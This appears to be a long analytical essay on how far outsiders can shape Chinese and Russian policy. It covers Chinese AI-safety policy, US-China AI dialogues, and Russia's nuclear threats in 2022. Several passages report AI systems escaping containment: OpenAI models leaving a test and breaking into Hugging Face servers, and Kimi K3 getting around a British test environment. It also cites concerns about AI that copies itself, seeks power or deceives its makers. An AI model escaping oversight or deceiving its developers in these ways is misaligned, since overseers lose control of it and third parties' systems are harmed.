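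Mearsheimer admits that the theory has exceptions. He deliberately leaves domestic politics out of it, and Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, complained that he gives the subject "short shrift". Yet Mearsheimer co-wrote a book arguing that a domestic lobby had pulled American policy on Israel away from America's strategic interests. He also thinks American officials helped China grow rich and powerful because they believed liberal theories about trade and democracy. By his own account, then, ideas led a great power to spend about 25 years building up the country that became its main rival. He can reply that the United States had no serious rival at the time and could safely make mistakes that China and Russia cannot. That would make China and Russia harder to influence than the United States, but not impossible to influence.

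China's nuclear history also fits the theory poorly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how China kept to a modest nuclear strategy for decades after its first test in 1964. Poverty explains some of this. But in 2010, when China had the world's second-largest economy and there was no world government either, it still had fewer than 300 warheads, while Russia and the United States had thousands each. A realist can attribute the buildup since then to China's growing wealth and its worsening relations with Washington, but Chinese leaders must also have changed their minds about how many weapons they needed.

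### Why great powers keep their most dangerous weapons

Adam Thomson, a former British diplomat and then director of the European Leadership Network (ELN), told an effective altruism conference in London in May 2023 that great powers "can and do ignore the rest of the world" (Thomson, 2023). He said their "existential capabilities", meaning weapons and technologies that could destroy humanity, have become part of their national identity. In his view, such states take risky and coercive actions because they have these capabilities, as Russia has done in Ukraine. He asked what any of them would gain by giving the capabilities up, and argued that none will do so while another keeps its own.

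A more recent example fits his description. Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The court has sought Putin's arrest since 2023. About 120 countries belong to it, but China, Russia and the United States do not.

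Thomson's point about holdouts applies to giving up nuclear weapons completely, but not to reducing them. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, even though Britain, France and China kept their arsenals throughout.

Thomson himself was not a sceptic, and thought that both the great powers and effective altruists had neglected diplomacy. He asked, "If you haven't done the diplomacy, where are you going to find the answers?" China, Russia and the United States control most of the danger, so progress with these three governments would remove a large part of it, even if they remained rivals in everything else. He wanted unofficial networks to carry ideas between them, and complained that people in the West focus on Western solutions and "not on what works for Russia or China".

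Thomson's main evidence was the January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. He said the ELN had done more for it than any other non-governmental group. The Chinese government also claims to have promoted it. Both may be right, but the five leaders might have signed such a mild statement anyway. Thomson also said the ELN would go out of business if it could not show results, so its claims deserve some care. The neglect of diplomacy does not prove that more of it would help, since people may neglect it because it seldom succeeds.

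### Advice from a rival

Leaders have good reason to discount what a rival tells them. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and an American warns him that it is. He believes Americans would give this warning 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because a slower China suits them. His estimate should then rise only to 27%. If the warning came instead from a Chinese scientist who he believes would also give it 90% of the time if it were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false, his estimate should rise to 69%.

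Chinese leaders have discounted arms control in this way. In 1964 the government called the previous year's treaty banning most nuclear tests a "big fraud" meant to protect the existing nuclear powers. The Union of Concerned Scientists finds in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that suspicion that arms control is a trick has continued to shape Chinese policy.

Listeners may discount a foreigner's claims less if he offers evidence they can check or admits things that embarrass his own country. Mearsheimer has argued for decades that the United States should slow China's growth, yet Chinese hosts kept inviting him and he drew huge audiences. Some told him he was the first American they had met who admitted that the United States was ruthless. But his listeners mostly wanted to find the flaw in his argument, so their interest didn't mean that he had persuaded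 anyone.

### Working on one's own government

Americans have far more access to their own government than to those in Beijing and Moscow. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing an American policy and a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing a Chinese one. The Chinese policy would have to matter more than 20 times as much to be the better target. If Mearsheimer's account of the Israel lobby is right, it is an example of how much organised citizens can influence a great power.

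Changing policy at home might also change policy abroad. Lyle Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, attributes China's nuclear buildup partly to American missile defences and nuclear doctrine. If he is right, an American who persuaded the US government to limit its missile defences might reduce the number of Chinese missiles without meeting a Chinese official. It is hard to know how large this effect would be. In 2022 the United States had only 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, mainly North Korean ones, while China was building about 300 new silos. Chinese planners may have expected much larger American defences, or they may want more than the ability to retaliate.

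Easy access does not guarantee success, because opponents have access too. An American who wants strict AI rules has to compete with companies that spend heavily on lobbying, while a Chinese expert's proposal may reach regulators who are looking for ideas. The argument is also weaker for non-Americans. A British or Japanese citizen can lobby at home but is an outsider in both Washington and Beijing.

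The comparison also depends on whether Washington is sometimes the greater obstacle. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, points out that Washington never formally answered Russia's offer to keep to the New START limits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that in October 2025 Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing. The National Institute for Public Policy describes an American government that is publicly committed to winning an AI race and has removed its predecessor's AI rules to move faster.

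China has also held up arms control. In September 2026 Trump called for arms-control talks among the three powers. According to Sputnik's *中國駐美使館* (2026), China's embassy in Washington replied that talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, finds that China avoids committing to transparency or to numerical limits on its nuclear forces. Lewis sees no clear end to the Chinese buildup, and thinks a three-way limit on warheads would need inspections beyond anything China has accepted.

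He suggests a simpler measure, in which each country pledges to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. By his figures, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged data, in 2022, and China has about 492. No country would have to dismantle anything, and they could count each other's weapons by satellite. American campaigners could press their own government to make the pledge, but Russia and China would have to agree too.

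### The view from Beijing and Moscow

Many Chinese and Russian writers think the United States is the power that needs restraining. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", leaving treaties and placing missiles in Asia. It wants the states with the largest arsenals to cut first, and cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads arms control at the Foreign Ministry, told the United Nations that the United States was seeking such superiority. In *El factor Rusia en la "estabilidad estratégica constructiva" entre China y EEUU* (2026), a Spanish translation of his article, the Chinese scholar Pang Dapeng blames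 Washington for upsetting relations among the great powers and calls Trump's unilateralism "extreme".

China's complaint has some merit, since the American stockpile is about six times as large as China's and the United States has left several treaties. But in the same document China promises never to join a nuclear arms race, which is hard to believe when its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's.

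Russian authors make similar charges. Karaganov and Suslov (2019) wrote in *Сдерживание в новую эпоху* ("Deterrence in a new era") that the United States "has been consistently destroying" the system of arms-control agreements. By then Russia had deployed the cruise missile that led Washington to leave the INF Treaty, so both countries contributed to the destruction. Chatham House reports that Russia's elites commonly see American support for democracy as a cover for overthrowing governments.

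Another Russian fear concerns Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in 2025. An American first strike might destroy most of Russia's missiles, and the shield might then stop the few that Russia could still launch. The Strategic Culture Foundation's *Новая ПРО США «Золотой купол» ломает логику ядерного сдерживания* (2026) argues that this could tempt Washington to strike. The US Treasury says Russian foreign intelligence directs this outlet, so the article is better evidence of what Moscow wants people to hear than of what its generals believe. But the reasoning is standard, and American critics of missile defence have made the same argument since the 1960s.

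Russian experts disagree about what to do. In *How to Prevent a Third World War*, Karaganov (2023) recalls having argued in an earlier article that using nuclear weapons could save humanity from catastrophe, an idea other Russian experts publicly rejected. The arms-control specialist Dmitry Stefanovich argues in *Стабильная стратегичность* ("Stable strategicness", Russia in Global Affairs, 2026) that knowing the other side's red lines is not enough and that lasting peace needs legally binding limits. Moscow's attention may also be shifting. *Разворот к Европе* (2026), InoSMI's translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes a Russian reassessment of the main threats that gives more weight to Europe.

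Chinese and Russian officials have protested against American missile defences for more than twenty years without stopping them, so they too have reason to doubt that outsiders can influence a great power.

### Why strong interests do not make influence futile

Even if every state puts survival first, its leaders can be wrong about what would help it survive. Suppose China has 600 warheads and its leaders expect a surprise attack to destroy 90% of them, leaving 60. If they believe an American shield would stop 20% of those, they would expect 48 to get through. If they believe it would stop 80%, they would expect only 12 to get through, and would think they needed 2,400 warheads to land 48. Their interest in being able to retaliate is the same in both cases, but their belief about the shield changes how many warheads they think they need.

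Outsiders can sometimes correct a belief like this, as American physicists helped to do in the Soviet debate on missile defence. Zhao (2020), a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that Americans and Chinese jointly study whether engineers could build a missile defence that works only against North Korean missiles. He also thinks foreign leaders should raise arms control with Xi directly, because China's experts are scattered and have little influence, and because even a symbolic endorsement from Xi would start a debate.

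The realist argument is strongest where the disputed belief concerns a rival's intentions, because Xi cannot find out by experiment what an American president will do in ten years. But Chinese scientists can test in their own laboratories whether an AI system tries to deceive its operators, so they do not have to trust the American who first raised the problem. Better information will not help, though, when leaders understand a danger correctly and accept it to get something they want more, as they might in a war over Taiwan.

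### Evidence that would refute the sceptic

A sceptic who infers a state's interests from whatever it does can never be proved wrong. If Gorbachev let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, the sceptic can say that it must have suited him. To make the theory testable, realists have to predict what a state's interests will lead it to do. They might say that China will accept no limit on its missiles until it has as many as the United States, or that it will not impose a costly AI safety test while American companies face none.

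A failed prediction would count most against the sceptic if foreigners had proposed the measure before Chinese officials were planning it, and if officials or archives later confirmed that the proposal had influenced the decision. It would also help to compare the decision with a similar one that no outsider had tried to influence. If China accepted a limit because Washington gave up something in return, that would refute the claim that outsiders can do little. It would not refute realist theory, which allows states to make bargains that serve their security.

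China's export policy is a partial test of this view. Medeiros found that American pressure worked best where Chinese officials already thought restraint was good for China. Their beliefs mattered, but it is less clear how much foreigners did to create them. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in the Shenzhen declaration will be another test. More statements that nobody should fight a nuclear war would fit the sceptic's view, but a Chinese limit on its nuclear weapons well below American numbers would not.

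None of this would settle whether Western citizens should work in their own countries instead. Researchers would need to compare what similar amounts of money and effort have achieved in Washington, Beijing and Moscow, counting the attempts that failed. Nobody has done this, and it would be difficult because failed private talks leave few records.

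## What has shaped China's policy on AI risk

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it. By November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. In the years between, foreign scientists and officials urged China to take such dangers seriously. Their efforts may have caused this change, but Chinese scientists, a series of accidents or the party's own interests could also have caused it. How much of the change can be attributed to a given attempt at influence depends on who said what first, and on whether the government has done anything it would rather not have done.

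### From Bletchley to *Qiushi*

MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty on superintelligence, includes Zhang's speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of encouraging Chinese statements. Four months after the speech, China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that many of AI's risks are international and call for cooperation, but they took on no specific duties.

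China's domestic documents then became more explicit, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) shows. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the drafting of a safety framework that came out in September 2024. Its drafters wrote that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and they made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. By October 2026 there was a third version, with a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

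Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and said that AI should always remain under human control. At the same conference China launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media, lists 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa but no major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as a way to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, so it is only partly a safety body.

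China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news organisation Caixin reported. The justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation.

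The strongest warning came on 16 November, when the party journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. He or she adds that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, AI could develop unintended goals and even endanger human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. Much of the essay is about other matters, such as faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power and water systems, and the export controls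 of "certain countries".

### What the unofficial dialogues produced

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial dialogues on the subject between China and the West. One of the oldest began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It originated at a Tsinghua conference that July, where people from Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, later led the American team. The members are experts on AI, cybersecurity and military affairs. Minderoo, an Australian foundation, pays for the meetings.

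According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two teams had met 14 times by June 2026. They have discussed how AI systems should identify targets, how armed forces can use them within international law, and how to test them. Early on they found that they were using the same technical terms in different senses, so they wrote a shared glossary and published it in August 2024. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the dialogue had built trust among the experts, but that tension between the two governments had limited its progress.

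The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of former officials. Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, founded them with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. There have been five meetings since October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and participants sign a public statement at each. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In London in 2026, they warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now.

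The CAC's framework of September 2024 resembles the Beijing red lines, since both mention AI that copies itself and seeks power. But a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, the month before the Beijing meeting, had already warned companies about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. These ideas had also been in published research for years, so the drafters could have found them without the meeting.

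The influence of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, is easier to trace. In July 2025 he went to Shanghai for the fourth dialogue, and then told the World AI Conference that the chance of people completely losing control of AI was 10% to 20%. A year later Zhong Yan (2026) repeated that figure in an article on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame if AI escapes control. The article also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the Earth in paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal. Hinton's visit gave the party's own writers an argument, though they might have found the figure in his many interviews elsewhere.

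### Who can claim the Biden-Xi statement

The most important result claimed for the dialogues concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kahl said his group had already agreed on this aim, and that its members were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Concordia AI, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, instead credits the official talks that the two governments held in Geneva that May. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the unofficial dialogue, calls those talks "shambolic" in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

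The order of events does not show whether the dialogue led to the statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for five years before the statement. But a year before it, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command, while the Biden administration was pushing for global rules on military AI. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that Biden and Xi had "opened a window" and that the two teams would support both governments. So the American side, at least, saw the dialogue as helping with something the leaders had begun.

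Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders had an 80% chance of making the statement with the dialogue and a 60% chance without it. Given that they made it, the chance that the dialogue made the difference would be 20 out of 80, or one in four. If China was already willing, the chance of a statement without the dialogue should be higher, and the chance that the dialogue made the difference lower. The experts may still have helped with the wording, since they had spent years on what such terms mean to each side.

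The statement also required little of Xi. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement and that neither leader was known to want software to launch nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the principle leaves both armed forces free to use AI for everything before the final decision, including the warnings a leader would act on.

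A small survey gives another reason for caution about what participants say they have achieved. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people active in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve. The result is only suggestive, because Kimmel surveyed just 13 people and chose them mostly from his contacts. The officials' pessimism may come from experience or from having dealt with China on harder subjects.

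### The official talks of 2026

The Geneva meeting ended without a joint statement, and China and the United States held no formal talks on AI risk for the next two years. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about chip controls. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington.

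When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume dialogue on AI. The first dialogue took place in September, the week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He Lifeng has far more authority than a Foreign Ministry department, but he also leads the economic talks, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. China may have sent a senior official because it now cares more about AI risk, because it wants chips, or both.

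Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Such a system could stop one side from mistaking a runaway program for an attack, if both sides use it. In 2023, when American forces were dealing with a Chinese balloon over the United States, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

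The two presidents took opposite positions in public. On the morning of their White House summit on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Roytburg observes that Xi's words closely matched what Bengio and others had told the Security Council the day before. Xi can hardly have taken them from that meeting, however, since he had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July. The next day the White House announced a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)

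The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent told an interviewer that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

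If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But neither government has put it in a written statement, and China's published record of the meeting is short. Nobody has defined a major military action or said how much a human must do, so a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute could count as involved. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had broken its word, so the understanding falls far short of what supporters of verified bargains want.

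### What Chinese companies must do before release

China has imposed strict rules on AI products, but mostly for other reasons. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of a chatbot or similar service and file the details with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice, the authorities can delay the launch. A February 2024 standard lists 31 risks to test for. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The first group of risks covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines the state or national unity. Others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard includes self-copying AI only as something to watch, with no test or pass mark.

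The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model and use it internally, or serve only foreign customers, without passing the test. If the danger is that a model will escape during training or help its makers build a more powerful one, a check just before public release comes too late.

On loss of control, the government has relied on guidance. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Chinese standards allow companies to commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, a measure Anthropic has suggested. China Daily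 reports that 17 Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, including promises to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them.

Chinese developers' practice has been less reassuring. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British government test environment, as American models have done elsewhere. Chinese developers are also attracted by the head start that self-improving AI could give a company. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing open-weight models.

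In the United States, where the president opposed new limits, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September that they were slowing some of their work for safety reasons. Thorbecke writes that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. China's leaders have thus accepted much of the warning about AI's risks but refused to slow their own companies down.

The Chinese government can delay a chatbot for giving the wrong answer about Taiwan, so it could also delay one for helping people make pathogens. But the rules that delay Chinese companies and cost them money still mostly restrict content to protect the party and the public, and the warnings about human survival have so far placed very little burden on companies. Part of the reason may be that scientists do not agree on how to test for loss of control.

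### Five explanations

If only one of these forces had been at work, the record since 2023 should look different depending on which it was:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign persuasion | China adopts foreigners' proposals after hearing them, including some it dislikes | It took up some of their arguments, but no proposal that it clearly disliked |
| Chinese scientists | Warnings start with experts and reach official documents later | This mostly happened, but the experts' new association has no power to regulate |
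| The party's interest in control | Binding rules cover threats to the party first | This happened for content, but open-weight models remain free |
| Alarming incidents | Warnings and rules follow accidents | Warnings grew louder in 2026, but the main ideas were already in official documents |
| Diplomatic advantage | Warnings appear at international events, along with complaints about the United States | This happened, but many warnings were for Chinese readers |

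Chinese scientists warned of AI's dangers early. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed two international statements on them in the first half of 2023 and told the UN Security Council that July that AI might one day cause human extinction. Official frameworks first described a loss of control over AI more than a year later. Zeng, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan now help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment calls the association's creation a significant victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

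Foreigners have also tried hardest to reach these scientists, which makes it difficult to separate the first two explanations. Yao spent decades at American universities before moving to Beijing in 2004, and both of the 2023 statements that Zeng signed came from American organisations. If scientific contact works, this is the pattern one would expect, with foreign ideas reaching a government through local experts it trusts. But Yao and Zeng can read the same research as Bengio and judge it for themselves. Crediting the dialogues would require knowing what Chinese scientists would have told officials without the meetings. Zeng warned the Security Council three months before the International Dialogues first met, which is a reason not to give the dialogues too much credit.

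Foreign evidence has probably mattered more than foreign advice. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign-policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, and pointed to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. Leaders discount a rival's warnings but may believe evidence they can test, and a Chinese analyst can check a report full of published research without trusting the person who wrote it.

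Accidents explain why the warnings became louder in 2026 better than how the concern began. In July two OpenAI models escaped a controlled test, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhong Yan's article appeared within days and opened with the claim that something long feared had finally happened. But the CAC had published its description of runaway AI almost two years earlier, and the guidelines on agents had come out in May. Xi gave his Shanghai speech at about the time of the break-in, so his staff probably wrote it without knowing what had happened.

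Officials also drew different lessons from the accidents. Zhong Yan blamed an American policy that leaves safety to the market. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's vital computer systems. That fear of American power could as easily lead China to build stronger models of its own as to seek limits on everyone's.

The party's interest in control accounts well for which rules are binding. It also makes the official language ambiguous. As Kimmel points out, when Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that people can switch it off, that China does not depend on foreign technology, or both. But the interest in control does not easily explain why the party allows open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its political restrictions. A party that cared only about control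 would probably have stopped companies from releasing them. The party seems to value the influence and economic growth they bring more than the control it gives up, at least for now.

Diplomatic advantage is the motive that best fits WAICO. An August article in the People's Daily (2026) presented China as a provider of AI "public goods" to the world, a flattering contrast with a country that restricts chip sales. Citing World Bank figures, Qing Yuan writes that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and accuses unnamed states of forming exclusive clubs. A follow-up article on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November calls for red lines and human control. But it recommends that rival countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would not help stop an AI system from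 escaping control.

Asia Society had reached a similar conclusion at the Shanghai conference in July. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with China, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make chemical or biological weapons had a better chance. The *Qiushi* essay makes the judgement about loss of control less certain, because Chinese officials can now cite the party's own journal when they raise the subject. Its publication in a theory journal for party members also suggests that the warnings are not meant only for foreign audiences.

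Most likely, Chinese scientists brought the danger to officials' attention with some foreign help, though nobody can measure how much, and the party adopted the ideas that suited it. Ideas from abroad did reach official documents, which counts against the strongest sceptics. The record also gives little support to the view that the regime has to change before it can take the risk seriously. But sceptics can point out that outsiders have not yet got China to make any significant sacrifice. Supporters of pressure cannot claim success either, because Washington has not offered to ease its chip controls in return for safety measures, and Qing Yuan cites those controls as a reason for the lack of trust.

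The comprehensive AI law would be a much better test of what shapes China's policy than another speech. If it mainly turns the existing content rules into statute, the party's interest in control will look like the main cause. If it sets out general principles with no enforcement, that would fit a government that wants diplomatic credit. If it requires companies to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before using them, even internally, and to stop if the models fail, the scientists' warnings will have changed what Chinese companies do. Drafting records and interviews with the advisers could then show where the idea came from, as they did for the rule that protects delivery riders.

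## What has moved Russia on nuclear weapons since 2022

Unlike China's AI policy, Russia's nuclear policy since 2022 has depended mostly on a few decisions Putin made while at war with Ukraine, which the West was arming. He has not used a nuclear weapon in the war. He has shut American inspectors out of Russia's nuclear bases, but promised to keep Russia's long-range nuclear forces within the limits of the New START treaty. Foreign governments have tried to influence these decisions by making threats and offers, and by asking Putin's friends to talk to him.

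### The alarm of autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces drove the Russians out of most of the Kharkiv region and were advancing on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion. In *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, a CNN report based on interviews with senior American officials, Sciutto writes that they feared the Ukrainians might surround tens of thousands of Russian troops around Kherson. Putin claimed the region as part of Russia, so the officials feared he might treat its loss as an attack on the country itself and use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, to stop the Ukrainian advance.

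The officials became more worried in October, when Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned several Western counterparts to say that Ukraine might set off a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Americans dismissed the story but feared that Russia was preparing an excuse. Western intelligence agencies had also learned that Russian officials were discussing a nuclear strike, though one American said they were at lower levels of the system.

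The United States never saw Russia prepare its nuclear forces for a strike. This was only partly reassuring, because Russia could have quietly moved one or two small weapons and fired them from launchers already at the front.

American officials warned Moscow through several channels. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to the Russian foreign minister, and the most senior American general called the head of the Russian General Staff. The Washington Times (2022) mentioned reports of secret talks between national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Putin's aides. President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to meet Sergei Naryshkin, the Russian intelligence chief. According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), Burns set out the serious consequences of using any kind of nuclear weapon. He found Naryshkin defiant about the war, but thought that Naryshkin and Putin had both understood the warning.

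The United States also urged other countries to speak to Moscow, above all China and India, because it thought Putin would pay more attention to them. The main public events came in this order:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September | Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, tells Putin in front of cameras that this is not an era of war |
| 21 September | Putin calls up reservists and says he is not bluffing about using every weapon Russia has |
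| 25 September | Sullivan says publicly that a nuclear strike would have catastrophic consequences for Russia |
| 30 September | Putin declares Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions part of Russia |
| 23 October | Shoigu makes his calls about a dirty bomb |
| 27 October | Putin says a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense |
| 4 November | Xi, meeting the German chancellor in Beijing, opposes the use or threat of nuclear weapons |
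| 9 November | Russia orders its troops to leave the city of Kherson |
| 14 November | Burns meets Naryshkin in Turkey |

### Whether the messages made a difference

American officials think China and India helped dissuade Russia from using nuclear weapons. One told Sciutto that the two countries' messages may have affected Russian thinking, but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively". Blinken was more confident just before he left office, saying he had "reason to believe" that China told Russia not to use nuclear weapons (Petrenko 2025, *China dissuaded Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine*). He also said that even a rise in the probability of nuclear use from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious. These officials had an interest in believing that their own diplomacy had worked, and neither Beijing nor Moscow has confirmed the conversation.

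The order of events is a reason to give the November messages little credit. Putin had publicly dismissed a nuclear strike a week before Xi spoke. Burns met Naryshkin only after Russia had retreated from Kherson, saving the troops whose loss the Americans thought might trigger a strike. The earlier warnings, and anything Chinese officials said in private, could still have affected Putin. But the retreat may explain why the danger passed, and Sciutto reports that the danger diminished as the front settled into a relative stalemate.

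It is also possible that Putin never meant to strike. Even empty threats were useful to him, because fear of escalation made Western governments slower to send Ukraine their most powerful weapons. A small nuclear weapon would have done limited damage to scattered Ukrainian units, might have contaminated land that Putin claimed as Russian, and could have brought NATO into the war. Later events support this view to some extent. Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Both struck Russia more directly than the loss of Kherson had, but Russia did not respond to either with a nuclear weapon.

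Burns took a position between these views. According to NBC Bay Area, he said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" in the autumn of 2022. But he also said that Putin was a bully who would keep making threats, and that the West should not be unnecessarily intimidated by them.

Even if the messages greatly reduced the risk of a nuclear strike, Russia's restraint would be weak evidence that they did. Suppose the chance of a strike was 15% without them and 5% with them. Out of 100 such crises, 85 would have ended without a strike anyway, and the messages would have prevented a strike in another 10. Given that no strike happened, the chance that the messages made the difference would be 10 in 95, or about 11%. But cutting the risk of the first nuclear attack since 1945 by ten percentage points would have been worth far more than the phone calls and flights cost.

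Putin had good reason to listen to China and India. They were buying much of the oil that Russia could no longer sell to the West, and China was also Russia's main source of electronics and machinery. Xi did not need to make threats, because Putin could work out what losing China's support would mean. China also had its own reasons to object, including that a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons might persuade Japan and South Korea to build their own. So the United States was asking China for something China probably already wanted, and may have added only information and urgency.

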